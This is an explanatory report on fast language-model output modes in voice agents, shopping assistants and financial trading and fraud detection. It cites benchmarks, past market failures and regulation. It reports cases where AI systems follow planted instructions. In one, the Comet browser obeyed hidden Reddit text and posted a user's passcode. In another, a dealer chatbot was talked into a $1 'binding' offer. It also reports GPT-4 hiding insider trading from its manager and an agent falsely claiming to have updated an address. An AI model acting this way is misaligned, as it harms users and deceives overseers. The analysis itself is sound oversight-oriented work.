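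Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI's announcement doesn't show how many requests reach 750 tokens a second. Callers will notice the requests that run slowly.

### What a stronger model would add

Most voice systems are one of two types. A cascade converts the caller's speech to text, passes it to an ordinary language model and reads the answer aloud. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces sound directly. The fast modes described earlier speed up text models, so they fit most easily into a cascade.

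*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice systems through 213 simulated calls about flights, staff benefits and computer support. A call passed on accuracy only if the agent completed the task, kept to the company's policy and the facts, and spoke details such as confirmation codes correctly. The study scored the timing of replies separately. Two of the cascades used the same speech recogniser but different sizes of OpenAI model, and a company without a fast mode faces a similar choice between a larger model and a smaller one.

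| System | Calls that passed on accuracy | Faithfulness to policy and facts (0 to 1) | Timing of replies (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade with GPT-5.4 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Cascade with GPT-5.4-mini | 21% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (speech-to-speech) | 47% | 0.36 | about 0.8 |

The larger model was much more accurate but much worse at responding on time. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on turns that involved a tool, while two less accurate ones took under 2.7. If generating text takes three of those five seconds, a 4.5-fold speedup would cut the total to 2.7 seconds. The company could then have the larger model's accuracy with about the delay of a smaller one. Bogavelli and colleagues don't say how the five seconds divide, so the real saving could be larger or smaller.

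The trade-off also appears within a single model. GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI speech model, answered 71.8 per cent of spoken reasoning questions correctly at minimal reasoning effort and 96.6 per cent at high effort. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that the time to produce audio rose from 1.12 seconds to 2.33. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* says low effort is the default to keep delays short. If the model spends all of the extra 1.21 seconds generating tokens, generating them 4.5 times as fast would cut the high-effort time to about 1.4 seconds.

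A customer's own figures support this. The Next Web (2026) reports that the property site Zillow says GPT-Realtime-2 raised its success rate on its hardest test calls from 69 to 95 per cent. Because the comparison is with OpenAI's previous voice model, it measures the value of a better model, not of speed.

Much of the gap between voice agents and the best text agents may come from reasoning. In text, GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of Ray and colleagues' 278 customer-service tasks, with as much time to think as it needed. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54 per cent. The best voice agent completed 51 per cent over a clear line.

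But that agent's score fell to 38 per cent when calls included background noise, varied accents and interruptions by the caller. Faster text generation doesn't help an agent that has misheard the caller. Ray and colleagues found that the most common obstacle was confirming the caller's identity, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out. In EVA-Bench, the cascades that transcribed names, codes and dates poorly also completed far fewer tasks.

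*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) removed the model's delay from its simulated calls, so slower systems were not at a disadvantage. The best of five commercial speech models still completed only 49 per cent of the tasks. Slow replies can't have caused the failures, though more time to reason might have prevented some of them.

Customers may not prefer the more accurate voice system. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), people generally preferred systems with a shorter wait before the first sound. Their favourite, a Gemini model at minimal reasoning, completed 74.6 per cent of its tasks, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort completed 91.5 per cent. A company that judges its helpline by how pleasant the calls are could therefore pick the less reliable system. A fast mode would weaken the incentive to do so by making the more reliable system quicker.

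OpenAI has begun to connect its flagship models to voice. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists versions of GPT-Live-1 labelled "Astra, medium" and "Sol, low". But companies may not be able to depend on Ultrafast for a busy helpline. Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026) reported on 13 November that demand far exceeded capacity and had led to usage limits. Helplines are busiest when a flight is cancelled or a payment system fails, and an agent that drops to a slower tier at that moment will leave callers waiting in silence.

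### What can go wrong during a call

A voice agent can say something false before any check has finished. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the agent told the customer "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything. Artificial Analysis also found conversations that sounded as if the agent had done what the customer asked, when the final step had failed. Speed didn't cause the false claim about the address, because the tools in that simulation responded instantly and the agent had no delay to cover up.

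In a cascade, faster output makes such statements easier to catch. A 60-word reply takes about 24 seconds to say at an ordinary speaking pace, but the model writes it in 1.5 seconds at 54 tokens a second and in a tenth of a second at 750. Software could therefore compare the whole reply with the record of completed actions before the caller hears the first word. A speech-to-speech model has no separate text to inspect first, so a check must either run after the audio plays or delay it.

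**Refunds, orders and account changes.** Speed makes it harder to stop one of these actions when a caller changes their mind. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests what agents do when someone withdraws a request, adds another or changes priorities while the first is still under way. Suppose a caller asks to cancel an order and says "no, wait" three seconds later, and the agent needs to generate 200 tokens before it submits the cancellation. At 54 tokens a second, the agent is still working when the caller speaks, but at 750 it has finished after about a quarter of a second.

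The agent may also act on words that weren't meant for it. The OpenAI system in τ-Voice reacted fastest of the three, but it correctly ignored coughs, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people only 6 per cent of the time. The other two did so 54 and 57 per cent of the time. Three systems are too few to show that quick reactions cause such mistakes. A company can reduce the risk by having the agent read the change back and wait for a yes, or by holding the action for a minute, as described earlier for emails. Callers lose little by this, since they care more about a prompt answer than about whether a refund goes through in one second or sixty.

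In 2022 Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy didn't allow that. The error didn't depend on how quickly the chatbot answered.

Speed can contribute indirectly to invented policies when a company chooses a weaker model to get quick replies. In EVA-Bench, the share of conversations that judges flagged for policy violations was on average 24.6 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech systems than for the other systems. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair, because a system that breaks off early has fewer chances to violate a policy. Comparing the two cascades in the table avoids some of this problem, and the smaller model was much less faithful. A fast mode that let the company keep the larger model would probably reduce invented policies.

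**Planted instructions.** In December 2023 a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything and to call each reply a legally binding offer. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. The dealer didn't go through with the sale. The chatbot's output speed did not contribute to the incident.

Instructions can also come from a web page. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed that Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, followed instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. Brave had asked it only to summarise the page, but Comet fetched a one-time passcode from the user's email and posted it as a reply. A faster agent would have left the user less time to notice and stop it, though speed did not cause the failure. Shopping assistants read product pages and reviews written by strangers, so they face the same attack.

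**Handover to a person.** The agents in DuplexWorld were not allowed to transfer calls, and even the best failed about half the time. In τ-Voice, some agents stopped responding after repeatedly failing to confirm who was calling, when a person should have taken over. Fast output caused neither failure. Speed matters more when the agent seems to be succeeding. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to join a call can stop a slow agent partway through a complicated account change, but a fast one may already have finished. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance which requests always go to a person. A fast model can then help with the handover, since it can write a 200-word summary of the call in less than half a second at 750 tokens a second, compared with five seconds at Standard speed.

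### Helping shoppers or hurrying them

OpenAI suggested in its August announcement that Ultrafast can answer product questions, check stock, personalise recommendations and fix checkout problems "before hesitation becomes an abandoned cart". But people hesitate for different reasons. A quick answer keeps a shopper who can't tell whether a cable fits their laptop from giving up on something they need. The pause is useful, though, to a shopper who may have started to wonder whether they can afford the laptop.

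Shops have long used pop-up discounts and countdown clocks on people who hesitate, and those need no language model. A fast mode lets a model work out a response to an individual shopper before they leave. In a ten-second pause, a model can generate 540 tokens at Standard speed and 7,500 at 750 tokens a second. With 7,500 tokens, it can check the stock, read the earlier conversation and draft an argument that addresses whatever seems to be holding the shopper back.

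The best evidence on how well such arguments work comes from politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with members of the public, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 text conversations. The AI changed people's opinions more than any of these groups did. In the charity experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

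In one of the experiments, the researchers limited both the speed and length of the AI's replies. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and started in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead of 4.1 percentage points over coached debaters disappeared. Because they changed speed and length together, the result doesn't show whether speed alone affects persuasion. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly describes earlier research in which factual detail mattered more than personalisation, though studies of personalisation disagree.

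A fast mode would probably add little to this effect. An average reader takes 74 seconds to read a 294-word reply. A model generates that reply in about seven seconds at standard speed and half a second at 750 tokens per second, so reading takes much longer than generation in both cases. Speed would matter more if it let a shop replace a weak model with a persuasive one, or look up more facts to use.

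Shopping also differs from these experiments because buyers usually want something already, can compare prices and know that the shop wants to sell. But the participants were poor at noticing false claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. A shop assistant that gets its facts wrong could therefore sell just as well as an accurate one, at least until buyers receive the goods and can check the claims.

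After five to ten months, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading helps a shopper only if it happens while they can still cancel.

Buyers in the EU and the UK can usually withdraw from an online or telephone purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a simple withdrawal function on their sites. Exceptions to the right of withdrawal include personalised goods, perishable food, and hotel rooms or event tickets for fixed dates, and buyers can lose the right to cancel a download once it starts. An assistant that hurries someone into a non-refundable hotel booking can therefore do more harm than one that hurries them into buying shoes. American buyers have less protection, as the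 Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives them three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales but excludes purchases made entirely online or by phone.

Other EU rules restrict how a shop may sell. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans pressure that significantly impairs a buyer's freedom of choice, and false claims that an offer is about to end. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, including marketplaces. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use deceptive or purposely manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, though few ordinary purchases would cause that much harm. None of these laws limits how quickly an assistant may respond, so a shop may interrupt a hesitating customer if its claims are true and the pressure stays moderate.

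A shop could judge whether its assistant is helping by counting cancellations and returns as well as completed sales. If it counted only abandoned carts, it would treat a purchase that the buyer regrets the next day as a success.

### Liability and disclosure

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning follows the ordinary rule that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers.

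Not every statement by a chatbot is a binding promise. A customer who reasonably relies on a plausible refund policy stated by a chatbot has a much stronger case than one who tricks it into selling a car for a dollar. Whether the company can recover its losses from the firm that supplied the model depends on their contract. Paying for a fast mode changes none of this, and a company that let its assistant issue refunds without a check would have trouble blaming the model's speed for mistaken refunds.

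Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and voice agents so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction, unless this is already obvious. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules did not change that date. The United States has no general federal equivalent, but some states have narrower rules. California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something online since 2019, and Utah requires many businesses to disclose that they are using AI when a customer clearly asks.

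These laws require companies to disclose that they are using AI, but not how fast it is or which model is answering. Fast replies may be a clue that a customer is talking to an AI. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated the AI 7.5 points more human when it wrote short replies at a human pace. But knowing that it's an AI may not protect a shopper much, because the researchers cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

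## Fast models in trading, payments and fraud detection

The fastest trading programs react to a new price within microseconds, or millionths of a second. A language model that generates 750 tokens a second needs about 1,300 microseconds per token. A decision that requires 200 tokens of reasoning and writing takes 0.27 seconds at that speed, compared with 3.7 seconds at 54 tokens a second. A program that reacts in 10 microseconds could act nearly 27,000 times in 0.27 seconds.

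Fast modes therefore can't compete with high-speed trading programs. They matter for financial work that takes seconds or minutes, such as interpreting news, researching a company, screening payments and trading over minutes or hours.

### How much thinking fits into the time available

| Task | Time available | Tokens at 54 a second | Tokens at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a price on an exchange | 10 microseconds | 0 | 0 |
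| Scoring a card payment | 0.2 seconds | 10 | 150 |
| Sending an instant payment in euros | 10 seconds | 540 | 7,500 |
| Trading on a news report | 1 minute | 3,240 | 45,000 |
| Researching a company | 1 hour | 194,000 | 2.7 million |

EU law sets the ten-second limit for instant payments, and the other times are illustrative. The table leaves out delays from tool use, the network and the wait for the first token. These delays matter most for short decisions. With half a second of them, the 200-token decision takes 4.2 seconds at the lower speed and 0.77 seconds at the higher one.

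OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast to analyse market signals, assess transactions and spot suspicious activity "while conditions are still changing". The trading firm Jane Street has tested it, but John Crepezzi's comment, quoted earlier, is about developers' work and doesn't show that the firm trades with it. Faster programming can still affect the fastest markets, because the code those developers write may trade in microseconds.

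Much financial work would gain little from faster output. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a report by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes one large insurer. Its underwriters used to take a business day to prepare a preliminary assessment in a simple case. AI now drafts one in about 45 seconds for them to review. A fast mode might cut that to 15 seconds, but the underwriters would take just as long to review the draft.

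### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4 per cent. They fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the main reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that September.

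1. At 2.32 pm, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
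3. At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.
4. Many individual shares kept falling because firms had paused their own trading systems, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.
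5. By about 3 pm, most prices had returned to sensible levels.

There is no official total for the losses. Investors who sold near the bottom lost money unless an exchange cancelled their trades.

The selling program recalculated only about once a minute, which a language model could do at Standard speed. But it sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, while the same company had once taken more than five hours over a sale of that size. The program's rule also wrongly treated heavy trading as a sign of willing buyers. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 trades within a minute, each round of sales would be larger than the last. With 12 trades, for example, selling one contract would lead the program to sell 1.08 more (9 per cent of 12), then 1.17, and so on.

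The program was not the only cause. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and that sellers already had difficulty finding buyers by mid-afternoon. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but experts disagree over how much he contributed to the crash.

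### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces its failure on 1 August 2012 to an unfinished software update. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

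The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched this program on. Knight had also moved the counter that the old program used to detect when an order was complete, and hadn't tested the program since.

From about 8.01 am, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the old program. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server received customers' orders and kept sending trades for them long after it should have stopped. Knight's servers made 4 million trades for 212 orders in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

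Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring tool showed trades only after they happened, raised no automatic alarms and didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to watch. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy. The servers stayed connected to the market while engineers looked for the cause. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old program too.

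No automatic limit stopped the orders, so they continued until Knight stopped them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If these positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have kept the loss to roughly $140,000. However, the account also held shares from other sources, so a block at $2 million might have interrupted ordinary business on other days.

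Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under its new market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### How far the two cases apply to language models

Knight's staff received warnings, but the system did damage faster than they could assess it, which is the problem a fast agent creates for its overseers. A fast mode might have helped them read the emails and compare the eight servers, but their best first step was to disconnect the servers, which required no diagnosis. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance on when to do so.

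A language model would have placed the orders far more slowly. At 200 tokens per order, one agent can place about 730 orders in 45 minutes at Standard speed and about 10,000 at 750 tokens a second. Placing 4 million in that time would take about 400 of the faster agents. A single agent could still cause large losses if each order were big enough, or if it gave a bad instruction to a conventional trading program that then placed the orders. An agent that updates trading software could also repeat Knight's mistake of leaving a server out of the update, and the software would then run at full speed however slowly the agent had worked.

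The software in both cases followed fixed rules. The selling program sold without regard to price, and Knight's old program couldn't detect that its orders were complete. A language model might detect that something had gone wrong, because it can process a wider range of information. But it can also misinterpret that information, follow instructions hidden in it, or answer the same question differently each time. Testers therefore can't check its behaviour as completely as they could have checked Knight's old program.

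### When many firms use one model

The FSB warns that firms relying on the same models, data or infrastructure may act alike and make a market panic worse. Suppose 100 firms each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to sell after a piece of news. If they decide independently, an average of 10 sell, and the chance that 30 or more do is about one in 40 million. If they all follow one model that gives them the same answer, the average is still 10, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all 100 sell.

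Real firms would give the model different instructions and data, so their decisions would fall between these extremes. Their models would also finish at different times, and a fast mode shortens the gaps. If the models use between 1,500 and 4,500 tokens to reach a decision, the orders arrive over 56 seconds at 54 tokens a second, but over only four seconds at 750. Buyers would have much less time to notice the lower prices and buy.

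Falling prices can also set off more selling. If each fall leads to another that is 90 per cent as large, an initial fall of 1 per cent grows towards a total of 10 per cent. If each round of selling takes one 200-token decision, the total fall after ten seconds is 2.7 per cent at 54 tokens a second and 9.8 per cent at 750. Faster output leaves less time to interrupt the fall, though it doesn't make the final fall any larger in this example.

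Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has made the best-known argument that AI will speed up financial crises. In 2024 he and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argued that a bank or fund in a crisis has to choose between staying in the market and running, and that if it expects others to run, it wants to run first because the last to leave get the worst prices. AI systems can work out what others are likely to do and act on it almost at once, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to have their own AI systems, direct links to those of private firms, and emergency lending that starts automatically.

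Their argument doesn't depend much on output speed, because a few seconds per decision hardly matter in a crisis that lasts an hour. The time saving comes from letting software make a decision that once needed a meeting. Bank runs have also become faster without AI. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. A fast mode would matter more if a crisis consisted of many short rounds of buying and selling, as in the price example.

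Experiments suggest that language models don't always copy other traders. In 2025, Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave models a trading task that earlier researchers had used to study herding among people. The models relied more on their own information than people had, and copied earlier trades less. They could still herd when the economists told them to maximise profit and copying was the most profitable choice.

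Alejandro Lopez-Lira, a finance professor at the University of Florida, built a simulated stock market that year in which all the traders were language models. They closely followed the strategies he gave them, even when those strategies lost money, and the market sometimes produced price bubbles. His results suggest that firms that give their models similar instructions might trade alike, even if the models have no tendency to herd. The traders in both experiments took turns, so a faster model had no advantage, and neither experiment can show how a fast mode would affect a market where traders don't take turns.

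### False news

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within minutes, then recovered once the news agency corrected the report. Simple programs that scanned headlines for alarming words probably contributed to the fall.

Language models can assess a report more carefully than a word-scanning program, but that takes time. A model that trades after 200 tokens of reasoning will act before any correction, whether it runs at 54 or 750 tokens a second. A firm could instead use the time a fast mode saves to check the report. If it allows its model ten seconds and each lookup takes 200 tokens plus one second of other delay, the model can check two other sources at the slower speed and seven at the faster. With seven checks, it would be more likely to find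 that no other news agency had reported an explosion.

Competition discourages such caution because a firm that checks seven sources trades later than one that checks none. When the news is true, the careful firm gets a worse price. It comes out ahead only if false reports are common or expensive enough to make up for the worse prices.

### Fraud alerts

Fraud detection is a more natural use for fast modes, because a bank has to decide before the money leaves. Most payments are honest, however, and even an accurate check therefore produces mostly false alarms. If *b* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *h* the share of fraud that the check catches and *f* the share of honest payments it flags by mistake, then

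share of alerts that are really fraud = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Running the same fraud check faster doesn't change the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which one in 1,000 is fraudulent. Its check catches 95 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments. It raises 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only 9 per cent of the alerts are correct. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, that share falls below 1 per cent.

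A language model could then review the alerts. Suppose it correctly flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent payments among them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | First check only | With a second check by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments stopped | 950 | 855 |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 50 | 145 |
| Honest payments blocked | 9,990 | 500 |
| Share of blocked payments that are fraud | 9% | 63% |

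The second check spares about 9,500 honest customers a day, but it lets 95 more frauds through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the amounts involved. If the average fraud costs the bank $1,000, those 95 frauds cost $95,000 a day, or about $10 for each customer spared.

If the model uses 1,000 tokens per alert, a review takes 19 seconds at 54 tokens a second and 1.3 seconds at 750. Only the faster review fits within the ten-second limit for instant euro payments. On GPT-6.2 Sol, output for all 10,940 alerts costs about $110 a day at Standard prices and $330 on Ultrafast, both small sums compared with the fraud. Using the model on all one million payments would cost about $30,000 a day on Ultrafast.

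The bank could also stay at standard speed and limit the model to 400 tokens per alert, which takes 7.4 seconds. A fast mode is worth buying here only if the extra reasoning improves the decisions, and the bank can test that on old cases.

Banks sometimes have more time. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 hours when they have good reason to suspect that someone has tricked the customer into making it. That is long enough for a person to phone the customer, so output speed hardly matters.

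### What financial authorities have found

In October 2025 the FSB told the G20 that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking AI's risks to the financial system, according to The Star's *AI’s growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) notes that the FSB was particularly interested in how much banks depend on a few outside suppliers.

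Fast modes may deepen this dependence, because few companies can run a frontier model at such speeds. In a market panic, a sudden jump in requests could also cause OpenAI to move requests from Fast to Standard, slowing firms' models just when they need the speed. The FSB adds that a supplier may change its model without enough notice, in which case many firms' behaviour could change on the same day.

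Use of agents in finance is growing, though much of it is experimental. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52 per cent of respondents from the financial sector said they were actively using agents, and more than half of those were running pilots. CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as existing uses.

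The FSB's draft guidance of June 2026 warned that risks from agents "can materialise at great speed" and that people can't realistically monitor every decision as it happens. It suggested that some monitoring may also need AI. It recommended human approval of every decision only where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.

The FSB strengthened its non-binding guidance in the final version, published on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that under it, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB now stresses that agents don't reason like people and that their behaviour can change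 when they get new tools or instructions.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June 2026 that agents could make markets more volatile if they react the same way to the same triggers. She said investors still use AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study herding by agents. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Breeden also said relying on a human to approve all of an agent's actions was "unlikely to be realistic".

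In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude and make it harder for others to find buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The full committee examined similar risks in its assessment that month, including those that arise when agents at different firms interact, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

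In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked at actual trading and found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. This is evidence that funds run with AI trade more often, but output speed makes no difference on a scale of weeks. The IMF recommended that exchanges and regulators review their trading halts.

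FINRA, which oversees American brokers, included among the concerns in its December 2025 annual report AI agents that act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that brokers track what agents do and restrict what they can access. The authorities worry mainly about how much agents are allowed to do without a person, and faster output worsens that problem mostly when an agent already has permission to trade or make payments.

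### Brakes that already exist

Exchanges and brokers have blocking checks that are much faster than the AI monitors described earlier. An order has a few fields, such as the share, the price and the quantity, so ordinary software can compare it with a limit in microseconds. The check adds no noticeable delay, even for an agent on Ultrafast.

| Brake | What it does | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|
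| Pre-trade limits | Block orders with abnormal prices or sizes, or beyond a customer's credit | US brokers with access to exchanges; EU firms that trade by algorithm |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once | EU firms that trade by algorithm |
| Single-share pause | Stops trades outside a price band, then pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds | US share exchanges |
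| Market-wide halt | Stops share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, again at 13 per cent, and for the day at 20 per cent | US share exchanges |

The SEC adopted the American rule on pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and it was in force when Knight failed. It also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. Knight's review had concluded that the firm complied, because staff had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked. They hadn't asked what would happen if the part that sent out orders went wrong. EU rules also require trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts within five seconds. In that time, an agent can generate 270 tokens at Standard speed and 3,750 at 750 tokens a second.

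The price bands for individual shares work well against fast models. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent either side of a recent average price for most of the day. In the earlier example of repeated selling, the fall would reach 5 per cent after about 22 seconds at 54 tokens a second and in less than two seconds at 750, but would stop there in both cases. The pause that follows gives people at least five minutes to find out what happened.

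Halts can also encourage investors to sell early. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had stopped trading on two days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them from selling. A fund with a faster model would have an advantage in such a rush, so it would have a reason to pay for speed that does nothing for the market as a whole.

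Breeden has raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Such a switch would be hard to use well. In the flash crash, the prices of some shares collapsed because many firms had switched off their systems and few buyers remained. Shutting down a model that half the market uses might also remove buyers as well as sellers, so briefly halting all trading could be safer than stopping only the AI.

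### Agents that work for customers

Rule 15c3-5 covers orders from a broker's customers as well as its own traders, whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. An individual whose agent buys American shares through an ordinary broker therefore has some protection. But the broker's limits mostly concern what the customer can afford and whether an order looks like an error. They won't stop an agent from losing its owner's savings in a series of normal-sized trades, and a faster agent can make more of those trades while its owner isn't watching.

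The limits also can't detect when an order is illegal because of the reason behind it. In 2023, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 trade shares in a simulation and sent it an inside tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid this from its manager. Its orders could have passed every check on price and size.

Many cryptocurrency exchanges fall outside these rules and never close. On 10 and 11 October 2025, as prices fell, exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders held with borrowed money. This happened within about a day, and no market-wide halt interrupted the selling. An agent trading there has only the limits its owner or the exchange chooses to set.

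Payments have no equivalent of a trading halt. The FSB recommends that financial firms require one or two people to approve an agent's payments above a certain value, keep a record of all its transactions and restrict its direct access to payment systems. These recommendations apply to a bank's own agents, but not to an agent that a customer has given a card number. The customer could give it a separate card with a low spending limit, which would cap the loss however fast the agent runs.
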